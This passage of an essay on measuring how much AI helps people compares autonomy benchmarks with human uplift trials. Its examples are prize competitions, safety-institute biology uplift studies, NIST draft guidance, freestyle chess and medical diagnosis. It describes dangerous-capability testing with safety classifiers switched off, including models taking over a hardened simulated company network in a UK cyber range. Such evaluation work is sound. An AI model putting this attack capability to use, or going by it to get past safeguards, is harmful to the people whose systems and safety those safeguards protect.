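In the brain-signal race, pilots imagined moving their hands or feet, or did mental arithmetic, and software translated the signals into commands. Most teams recalibrated the software before every training session. Two teams did so only when accuracy fell or the pilot was dissatisfied, which gave the pilot something stable to learn. Those two teams won all three events held between 2016 and 2020. Their success suggests that constant recalibration can interfere with a person's learning, though they may simply have had gifted pilots. Testing the software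 alone, on recorded brain signals, couldn't reveal such an effect because no pilot would be learning to use it.

A Cybathlon result measures the pilot and the device together. If the pilot can't do a task at all without the device, the result also measures the uplift from the device. But each team chooses its own pilot, so the results can't show which device is better. Suppose that device A is 20 seconds faster than device B for the average pilot, and that pilots' times vary with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. With one pilot each, B wins about 32% of the time. With nine randomly assigned pilots each, B has the better average only about 8% of the time.

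The winning devices have not become everyday products, at least in the brain-signal race. Seven years after the first event, Jaeger and colleagues, some of whom run the competition, wrote that such devices were still not robust enough for daily use and rarely left laboratories and clinics.

### The Global Learning XPRIZE

XPRIZE, an organisation that runs large prize competitions, launched its $15 million Global Learning prize in 2014. It asked for tablet software that could teach children basic reading, writing and arithmetic within 15 months, without a school or teacher. EdSurge (2019) reports that 198 teams applied and that five finalists received $1 million each in 2017.

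The finalists' software then went to children in Tanzanian villages. XPRIZE reports 2,500 tablets in 141 villages, while Education Next's *Taking Tablet Learning Global* reports 2,700 children in 170 villages. The Tanzanian government, UNESCO and the World Food Programme carried out the trial, and independent researchers tested the children before and after it, according to onebillion (2019), one of the finalists. In May 2019, onebillion and Kitkit School shared the remaining $10 million, which was for the software that produced the largest total learning gains.

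At the start, 7% of the children could read a single word of Swahili. By the end, 30% could read whole sentences. The share who could answer at least one simple addition or subtraction problem rose from 23% to 66%. These figures combine all five products. They do not measure uplift, because some children would have learned to add in 15 months anyway. XPRIZE describes the study as a randomised controlled trial, so the researchers could estimate uplift separately.

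This was an assistive metric for the children but closer to an autonomy benchmark for teachers, since the software had to work without them. That made sense where teachers were scarce, but it shows that a prize giver has to decide whose performance to measure. A prize for software that helps a teacher with a class of 200 would have led to different products.

Both winners reached many more children afterwards. XPRIZE reports that onebillion's tablets have reached 750,000 children in 17 countries, and that software from Enuma, the company behind Kitkit School, has reached more than 14 million young people. These are the prize giver's own figures, and they don't measure how much the users learned.

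### Why autonomy is easier to race

| | Grand Challenge 2005 | AI Cyber Challenge | Cybathlon 2024 | Global Learning XPRIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists | 23 | 7 | 67 | 5 |
| People in the scored test | None | None | One pilot per team | About 2,500 children |
| Length of the final | Up to 10 hours | About 143 hours | 3 days | 15 months |
| How a team could rehearse | Drive in a desert | Run the system on public code | Practise the published tasks | Find children and wait |

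The expense of involving people doesn't fully explain the difference, because testing a machine can be expensive too. DARPA spent $7.8 million running the 2005 race, almost four times the prize. It needed more than 200 staff in the last two weeks, and 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles.

Rehearsal matters more. Stanley had driven many hundreds of miles by itself before the race, and after each failure the team could change the software and try again. Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose coding agent attempt to repair all 63 planted flaws for about $120 in model fees, plus a week of expert checking. But a team building tablet software had to wait 15 months to find out what it would achieve in that time. Carnegie Mellon University's *What is the Global Learning XPRIZE?* describes how the university's RoboTutor team began testing with children in a home and at the university's own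 children's school in 2015. Those tests could show that a screen was confusing, but not how much children in a village would learn.

Differences between people also make the results harder to interpret. If XPRIZE divided the children evenly among the five products, and 15% of the variation in scores was between villages, the trial had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap of less than about a third of a standard deviation between two products. XPRIZE credits Kitkit School with the highest gains, but splitting the prize would be reasonable if Kitkit School's lead was smaller than that.

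Buyers also affect what happens after a prize. Driverless cars had a large commercial market, and the military had a target from Congress to meet. Children in remote villages can't buy software, so onebillion needs governments and donors to pay for it. It now aims to reach every primary school child in Malawi by 2029. People with disabilities face high prices, and many need a device fitted to their own body, so few companies can sell one design in large numbers.

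### Do prizes steer research?

Prizes are popular, but there is little evidence that they work. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found only one study that tried to establish whether prizes with goals set in advance cause more innovation. That study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, examined the farm machinery and other technology that competed for awards from the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939. One of its estimates links each additional medal to 8% more patents. Kudymowa and colleagues trust the direction of the effect but doubt that the result generalizes well to modern prizes.

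A second study, Sigurdson's doctoral dissertation, compared participants in the 2005 Grand Challenge with similar researchers who had not entered. Over the next ten years, the participants had 31% more co-authors a year and were more likely to work with people from other disciplines. The comparison accounts for earlier differences between the groups, but the participants may already have been moving towards broader projects. Having more co-authors also doesn't mean that they invented more.

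The largest study, by Jin, Ma and Uzzi, covers 405 scientific prizes awarded for past work. It found that topics gained about 40% more publications than similar topics in the five to ten years after a prize. Newcomers to those topics increased by 37%. This is good evidence that recognition draws researchers to a subject, although judges may be skilled at choosing subjects that are about to grow.

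A large prize can also attract private spending, which Kudymowa and colleagues guess is typically two to ten times the prize's value. They did not check the figures behind this guess, and researchers may be less likely to study prizes that attracted nobody. Kudymowa and colleagues also conclude that prestige motivates entrants more than cash.

However, *Prestige and Profit*, a study of awards that Britain's Royal Society of Arts gave between 1750 and 1850, finds that inventors with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. If that still holds, a prize for assistance will have the most effect on products from which companies expect to earn little, such as tools for village schools, and the least where companies already compete for customers.

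None of these studies compares a prize for autonomy with a prize for assistance in the same field. They suggest that a prize can get people to work on a problem, but they do not show how much changing the entry rules would redirect that work.

### Recent prizes for working with AI

Several recent competitions promote collaboration between people and AI, but they don't score people while they use AI. Stanford University and Google DeepMind's challenge on AI in organisations invited research ideas, according to Stanford HAI's *Researchers Worldwide Compete to Shape the Future of AI in Organizations*. Stanford Accelerator for Learning's *Research and innovation grants* offered $400,000 for projects to "augment" teaching, learning and careers, and a panel scored the proposals partly on their plans for measuring results. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *2026 NI Prize* honours partnerships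 between people and machines, but the winners are chosen by nomination.

The first criterion in one contest's scoring guide, *Judging Criteria*, is uplift, meaning whether an entry helps "a thoughtful person reason better" about a disputed question. The contest offers between $5,000 and $50,000. Judges are supposed to try the tools and compare them with what existing AI research tools produce. Trying a tool is better than reading a proposal, but a judge may like a tool without reasoning any better with it, and the contest has no comparison group working without the tool.

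A bill in Congress could lead to a stricter test. It would direct the National Science Foundation to run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million and to set success metrics and validation protocols for each (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026). The foundation could choose uplift as a metric, although the bill's summary doesn't mention it.

### Rules for an assistive prize

Acemoglu and colleagues have proposed competitive prizes for pro-worker AI, and freestyle chess already has tournaments for human-machine teams. A sequel to the AI Cyber Challenge could bring the two ideas together by scoring programmers who repair flaws with an AI system's help. The rules might be:

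1. Five finalists hand over their systems, which the organiser freezes and runs with equal computing budgets.
2. The organiser recruits 600 programmers and randomly assigns 100 to each system and 100 to a control group with ordinary tools. Teams can't bring their own testers.
3. Everyone gets an hour of training and then eight flaws to repair, with 30 minutes for each.
4. The flaws come from a set of 80 that the organiser writes after freezing the systems.
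5. Each programmer receives a short briefing on what the software's users need. The system learns this only if the programmer passes it on.
6. Experts who don't know which group a repair came from decide whether it fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The system with the highest uplift wins, provided that the uplift is clearly above zero.

Without the fifth rule, a strong system might do all the work while the programmer clicked "accept". Real programmers know things about their project that are not in the code, and a good assistant has to ask about them. The organiser should also publish the score each system gets when it works without a programmer.

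If about half of the repairs succeed and programmers' underlying success rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference between two systems. Paying the programmers $100 an hour would cost $300,000. Checking the repairs could cost more. Zhang and colleagues needed about one person-week to review 55, so reviewing all 4,800 at that pace would cost about $350,000, though automatic tests could filter out the obvious failures first.

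Teams would still need to practice before the final. The AI Cyber Challenge held three unscored rounds before its own final. An assistive prize could do the same by lending each team 20 programmers for each practice round. This would add $150,000, bringing the total cost to about $800,000, roughly a tenth of what DARPA spent to run the 2005 race.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to the AI Cyber Challenge, and smaller teams built the competing systems on top of commercial models. An assistive prize could work the same way. A few million dollars in prize money would not tempt a leading developer with billions in quarterly revenue, but small teams could compete for it by designing the best way of working with a model, and the developer whose model helped programmers most could advertise the result.

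## AI safety institutes: measuring what people can do with AI

A government that wanted to run an assistive trial on the scale of that prize could adopt a method from AI safety institutes. The institutes need to know whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon, and the most direct way to find out is to give the chatbot to some amateurs and compare them with others who don't have it. The same method could show whether a chatbot helps a nurse or a bookkeeper, but so far the institutes have used it mainly to study harm.

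### How an uplift study works

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies. The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES (2026), lists human uplift studies as one type of evaluation, and its definition of them covers useful tasks as well as dangerous ones.

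Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe an unusually thorough example. They wanted to know whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that somebody could misuse to make a virus. The trial ran as follows:

1. **Recruit.** The researchers found 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI.
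2. **Randomise.** They put 77 people in an AI group and 76 in a control group by chance, so that talent and motivation would be similar in both.
3. **Fix the time and tools.** Everyone had the same laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both groups could search the internet, but only the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The control group's laptops blocked chatbots.
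4. **Score blind.** Assessors who didn't know which group a person was in checked the work against fixed criteria.
5. **Compare.** The researchers compared the two groups' success rates. They had registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

The models ran without their developers' safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what the models could contribute when requests weren't screened.

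### Two trials with beginners

The main outcome in the laboratory trial was whether participants completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the AI group's completion rate were at least 20%, about three times the control group's. Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical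 task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

An inconclusive trial is not enough for either a buyer or a safety institute. A buyer wants evidence that a product helps and should look at the lower end of that range, since at 0.74 the product might do harm. A safety institute should look at the upper end because it wants evidence that a model isn't dangerous, and at 2.62 the model might more than double an amateur's chances.

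The participants were poor judges of how useful AI was. Over the weeks, people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Written and computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed specialists working without AI on three of the four tests for which the researchers had specialists' scores. But the models often did better alone than the beginners did with them, so synergy was often negative even though uplift was large.

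The size of that gain is less certain than the interval implies. Ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, usually did one long task each. One of the strongest models came out halfway through the study, and a few participants found some of the test questions online.

Both studies used models from 2025, and current ones may help much more in a laboratory. Even so, the contrast suggests that written questions may overstate how much AI helps people with practical work. A beginner with a chatbot can describe a procedure correctly and still fail to carry it out, and the same could be true of a trainee electrician.

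### The trouble with control groups

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. The 16 studies they discussed covered software engineering and medicine as well as biology and cybersecurity, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. Researchers therefore already use the method to measure both helpful uses of AI and misuse, though mostly outside government, since only one of the 16 people worked for a government institution.

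The median study had 110 participants. A study that splits that many people evenly between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.53 standard deviations. The AI tutor in Sierra Leone produced half that gain, so a typical uplift study would probably have missed it.

The people interviewed also worried about control groups that use AI anyway. Suppose that a share c of the control group does so and gains as much as the AI group. If the true uplift is U, the study will measure

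(1 − c)U

If 30% of the control group uses AI despite being told not to, a true uplift of ten points looks like seven. The study would also need about twice as many people to detect it, because the number required rises with 1/(1 − c)², where c is the share of the control group that uses AI. In the laboratory trial, only four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. But those participants worked in one building on laptops that the researchers controlled, and an institute could hardly impose those conditions on accountants for two months.

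METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon, had a similar problem in the follow-up to its 2025 trial with programmers. In the original trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. In the follow-up, reported in 2026, some programmers stayed out of the study because they were unwilling to work without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

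This can hide most of a tool's benefit. Suppose programmers have 100 tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI cuts the time to one hour on half of them and makes no difference to the rest, so the total falls from 200 hours to 150, a saving of 25%. Now suppose they hold back 40 of the 50 tasks on which AI helps. The remaining 60 take 120 hours without AI and 110 with it, so the measured saving is only about 8%. Assigning the tasks at random doesn't correct the error, because the programmers have already chosen which ones to enter.

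One solution is to stop asking anyone to work without AI. In a set of questions about how to measure AI, NIST mentions people working with AI as a possible baseline. An institute could compare people using a new model with people using last year's, and few would refuse to take part. This would measure the gain from the newer model, not the full uplift from AI. Adding up these gains over several years would increase the margin of error. If each comparison has a margin of four points, the total over four independent comparisons has a margin of eight. An institute could avoid this by comparing every new model with the same old open-weight model.

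Models can also change during a study, as happened with the written biology tests. Paskov and colleagues report that people who run these trials want fixed versions of models, shared libraries of tasks and agreed rules for control groups. They also want to bring participants to a similar level of skill with AI before the trial starts.

Studies often confuse how skilled people are at using AI now with how skilled they'll be a few years after its release. One interviewee said that studies usually measure the first, while safety decisions depend on the second. An institute could get some idea of the difference by adding a third group that receives several weeks of training in using AI. A hospital planning to train its staff could also use the result.

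Some researchers are trying to turn this experience into common rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) starts from a framework that social scientists use to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusions, and adds a principle about openness so that others can check and repeat a trial.

### NIST's draft on uplift

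The US government is now writing its own guidance. NIST's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its documents now use "SI" in place of "AI".

On 24 November 2026 the centre released the first public draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and it is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The title applies equally to dangerous and useful tasks, and NIST has shown interest in the useful ones. In March 2026 it announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets researchers study data without taking possession of it. NIST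 said the work would inform advice on measuring effects such as "workforce or productivity uplift".

A trial with bookkeepers and a trial with would-be attackers need the same randomisation, fixed conditions and blind scoring, so one guide could cover both. People who want assistive metrics could use the comment period to ask NIST to include a worked example from an ordinary job and to recommend that every report give separate scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. The AI-alone score would also be useful to safety institutes, because a model that does better alone than with a beginner may become more dangerous as beginners learn to use it.

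The uplift draft came ten months after a draft on automated tests, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the earlier draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every aim of an evaluation, and said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks less effective where people are involved in using the system. Most buyers are short of time or expertise, so these benchmarks still appeal to them.

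NIST will also rank models through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models for tests on data that nobody outside the programme has seen, which prevents the kind of contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. The first three tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST plans to add tests over four phases until there are hundreds, automate them fully and publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

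AITE resembles the main task at TREC but has no equivalent of TREC's interactive track, in which people used the systems. NIST could add one cheaply by choosing one AITE task each year and giving the leading models to people who do that work. In genomics, for instance, it could check whether the top-ranked model also helps laboratory staff the most.

The fourth project, NIST's TEVV-Athlon, leaves more room for measuring what people can do with AI. NIST published a draft of the framework in August 2026. Its name combines "test, evaluation, verification and validation" with "decathlon". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives the aim as assessing real-world impact. An organisation works through four stages to design its own assessment, made up of several events that each produce data on something it cares about. A benefits agency could make one event an automated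 accuracy test and another a trial with its caseworkers. But because each organisation designs its own events, the results would be as hard to compare as the usability reports for health records.

### What governments publish about models

The scores that governments give named models mostly measure what the models do alone. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy network in every run they completed, with no human help. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

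The conditions favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The test doesn't show how much harder it would be to attack a company with an alert security team.

Like METR's time horizon, this autonomy score serves as a safety warning. The institute considered the result consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk under the company's own safety rules. But a report that a model has beaten the hardest government test also advertises the model's power. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra had already promoted the model partly on its perfect score for exploiting security flaws.

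The institute could use the same simulated network to produce an assistive metric. It could recruit 60 security staff, give half of them an AI system, and time how long each person takes to notice an intruder and shut it out. The results would help companies decide whether to buy the system for defence. They would also make the attack results easier to interpret, because the danger from AI attackers depends partly on how much AI helps defenders.

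Cost and speed help explain why autonomy results are more common. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the network cost $168, not counting the work of building the network. The laboratory trial scheduled almost 24,000 hours of participants' time, which would cost about $480,000 at $20 an hour. It also took nearly eight months from the first session to publication. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal gives, they would have more than quadrupled in that time.

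Research intended to study uplift doesn't always measure it. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much help a beginner could get from a model in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But DualChem is an autonomy benchmark, because it measures how well models themselves answer 600 expert-written questions. Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically right about half the time, while the best reached roughly 67%.

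Its results may not predict uplift well. In the written biology tests, beginners often scored lower than the models they were using, so a model's accuracy could overstate what a beginner would achieve. It could also understate what a beginner would achieve, because a person can ask follow-up questions and compare several models' answers. A trial with 100 beginners on a sample of the 600 questions would show how far to trust the results on the rest.

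### Should the institutes measure benefits?

One view is that the institutes should stay with security, where their mandate is clearest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Few other bodies can do this work, since it may require secret information or models without their safeguards. The institutes depend on developers for access to those models, and a company might share less if the same institute also ranked its product below a competitor's for helping teachers. The institutes also lack an education ministry's knowledge of teaching.

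The first reason to measure benefits is that outsiders could check the method. Security concerns keep many uplift studies partly or wholly private. For security or commercial reasons, researchers didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. An institute could publish every detail of a trial with bookkeepers, including the tasks and the raw data, so outsiders could find mistakes in a method that it also uses in private studies.

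Benefit trials can serve security directly as well. Developers add filters to stop models from giving dangerous help, and a filter may also block useful help. Suppose that an institute tests one filter with two kinds of people and gets these success rates:

| | No AI | AI with filter | AI without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs at a dangerous task | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| Students at ordinary laboratory work | 55% | 64% | 70% |

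The filter removes five of the six points of dangerous uplift, but also six of the 15 points of useful uplift. An institute that tested only the amateurs would find the filter excellent and would not learn how much help the students lose. With both rows, it could ask the developer for a filter that blocks as much danger but hinders the students less often.

This second argument is stronger because it fits CAISSI's existing mandate, which includes research on "harnessing and securing" the potential of AI systems. A body that advises on safeguards has good reason to measure how much useful help people lose because of them. A CAISSI ranking of tutoring software would be harder to justify. A buyer or regulator that knows the field is better suited to produce one, using the institute's rules for recruiting people and scoring their work.

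A national measurement laboratory could also run assistive tests. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement with government funding. In September 2026 the centre asked for evidence about which testing problems it should tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that people may use the same AI system in different workflows and with different amounts of human oversight, so buyers have to interpret test results accordingly. If the centre took up assistive testing, the AI Security Institute could concentrate on danger. In the United States, NIST could divide the work similarly between CAISSI and the parts of the agency that run AITE and the TEVV-Athlon.

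### What the institutes can demand

CAISI has no power to compel developers and works through voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its plans for an assistive trial could decline to help. CAISI is also unlikely to campaign for compulsory tests at home, because its mandate includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

For many assistive trials, that wouldn't matter. Dangerous-uplift studies often need models without their safeguards, and only the developer of a commercial model can supply those. A trial of everyday usefulness should use the product that customers get, which an institute can buy. CAISI already assesses models without partnering with their developers. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose developers had released the weights for anyone to run. It could test the same models with a few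 hundred office workers. A developer could still threaten to withhold its next unreleased model from security testing, and an institute would lose more from that than it would gain from measuring how well a model helps with spreadsheets.

Changes of name and mandate are a more serious problem. The American centre has changed its name twice since mid-2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the international network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also dropped "Safety". Some of the work has continued, including joint testing by the American and British institutes. But assistive scores are most valuable as a series that runs for years with the same kinds of people and tasks, and new leaders can easily cancel a slow programme they didn't start. NIST kept TREC going through several changes of government by leaving it with career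 measurement scientists and sharing the cost with outside partners.

A published score would still need to affect which models people use. One way to achieve this could be through CAISI's agreement to support testing for USAi, the platform where federal agencies try out AI models. If USAi showed how much each model had helped a sample of federal employees, agencies could consider this when choosing a model, and developers would have a reason to look for ways to raise their scores.

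## Freestyle chess: when human help stops adding to the score

A score for how much a model helped federal employees would mean little if the employees only passed on its answers. That could happen in many jobs as models improve, and an institution that rewarded assistance would then be rewarding work the model did alone. Chess offers a test of this objection, because people and programs competed as teams while the programs were overtaking the best human players.

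### Two amateurs with three computers

In freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including chess programs, known as engines. The largest tournament series, PAL/CSS, had eight events between 2005 and 2008. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first with three computers and four engines. In the final they won 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and a colleague rated above 2600, who also had computers.

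Cramton's rating was 1685 and Stephen's was 1398. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Without computers, Cramton could therefore have expected to score about half a point in 100 games against a player rated 2600. Nearly all of the team's strength came from the engines and the way the two men used them.

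Expensive hardware did not guarantee success. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware and up to 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later concluded that a "weak human plus machine plus better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Saghafian and Idan (2024) quote his conclusion in full in *Effective Generative AI*.

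The 2005 tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule. The final lasted four games, and the larger Hydra had some human help, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. A team using Hydra's hardware then won the second event.

By 2007 a computer could nearly win a freestyle tournament without a human partner. In the main stage of the sixth PAL/CSS event, a 32-processor computer playing alone came first among 112 entrants (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*), but it came sixth in the ten-player final. The winner was Vasik Rajlich, who wrote a leading chess engine and played with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

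*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances by freestyle players with a similar number by engines from the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 as the judge. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the judge's chosen moves, and they kept their lead on this measure even when the comparison included engines up to 2013. But their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines', and by that measure engines had caught up by 2008. Engines have become far stronger since 2013, and a player who overrules one today is much more likely to be wrong than right.

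### What happens to the measures

If a player copies every move the engine suggests, the team's score f(K, L) equals the engine's own score f(K, 0). Synergy is zero. Another minute of the player's thought changes nothing, so the marginal value of human time is zero too. But uplift becomes

f(K, 0) − f(0, L)

which is the engine's score minus the player's unaided score. This can be enormous. It also ranks engines exactly as an autonomy benchmark would, because it subtracts the same number from each of them. Anyone who paid for a trial with people to obtain this ranking would be wasting money.

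As the earlier example of bank staff showed, a person who sometimes overrules the AI can do worse than one who copies it. Staff who catch a share c of its mistakes and wrongly overrule a share r of its sound decisions improve the results only while the AI's error rate is above

r / (c + r)

The bank's staff catch 70% of the model's errors and overrule 5% of its sound decisions, so their review stops reducing errors once the model's error rate falls below 6.7%. More careful staff who overrule only 1% of sound decisions lower that threshold to 1.4%, but a good enough model's error rate will fall below that too.

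### What the experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis described earlier, which found positive uplift but negative synergy, drew on 370 comparisons. Its preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), illustrates the pattern with two tasks from one research team. The AI was right 73% of the time on both.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Uplift (points) | Synergy (points) |
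|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 | 9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Uplift can mislead an institution that is free to choose who does the work. The AI helped people more with hotel reviews than with birds, yet it was best at spotting fake reviews when it worked alone.

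The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27 standard deviations) and an apparent gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

Most of those experiments used older systems that classified things or made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Average uplift was 0.53 standard deviations, close to the earlier 0.64. Average synergy was −0.35, compared with −0.23 before, but the margins of error overlap, so the losses may not have grown.

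The synergy figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most of the studies never tested the AI alone. More than nine in ten of all the comparisons could not have shown whether the person improved on the AI's own performance. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and included only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models.

The new analysis offers some support for Kasparov's point about process, since both uplift and synergy were higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice in more than 95% of cases, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Many of the disappointing results therefore come from one rather poor way of working together.

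### Problems chosen because AI fails at them

CentaurEval, the programming test described earlier, did find synergy of about 12 points. The gain was largest on the hardest third of the problems, where the number solved in 30 attempts rose from two to seven. The AI alone solved none of its own set of hard problems. It also contributed ideas, with 51% of participants adopting a fundamentally different approach that it had proposed.

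But the researchers had chosen the problems because AI failed at them, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for collaboration is "model-relative rather than a fixed task property". Replacing the problems that newer models can solve would keep the test difficult but hide the decline in the need for human help that the objection predicts. If problems that need a person made up 20% of programmers' work today and 2% in five years, the test could show 12 points of synergy in both years. An institution that wants to know how much people still contribute should draw its tasks at random from real work.

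### Diagnosis without a joint score

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis shows how far ahead an AI system can be. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, describes a task in which a doctor or an AI system reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before naming a disease. A language model that holds the full case file reveals each finding only on request. The 304 cases come from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series of especially difficult cases.

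The journal *Science* published the final study in October 2026. *Better than doctors* (Park, iNews24, 2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

None of these figures is for a physician working with MAI-DxO, so we can't calculate uplift or synergy from them. A physician who always accepted its diagnosis would gain 47 points over one with textbooks, and synergy would be zero. A physician who overruled it in a random fifth of cases, and was right in 36% of those, would score about 74%. Her uplift would still be 38 points, even though patients would have done better if she had always accepted its diagnosis.

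The comparison is less one-sided in real practice. Park notes the criticism that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, not to generalists working alone. The simulated patient also answers in precise clinical language, whereas many people in the British chatbot study left out important symptoms. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adding a group of physicians who use the system would show whether they catch its mistakes or introduce new ones.

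### Jobs that require a person

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift is still worth measuring after synergy has gone, because law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation. If a doctor must approve every prescription, a hospital can get only the performance that doctors achieve with the AI, even if the AI would do better alone.

In that case, joint scores may become more useful as models improve. Suppose two models score 97% and 98% alone, but doctors using them score 94% and 85%. The first model might explain its answers more clearly, or give doctors less reason to overrule it when it is right. An autonomy benchmark would favour the second model by one point, while a centaur evaluation would favour the first by nine. Joint scores add nothing to the ranking only if people pass on every model's answers equally well, and the negative synergy in experiments suggests that people often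 lose some of a model's accuracy.

This reply justifies measuring the joint result, but not requiring a person to take part. A hospital can't defend a rule that results in nine fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 by pointing out that its doctors would do even worse without the AI.

### What people can do afterwards

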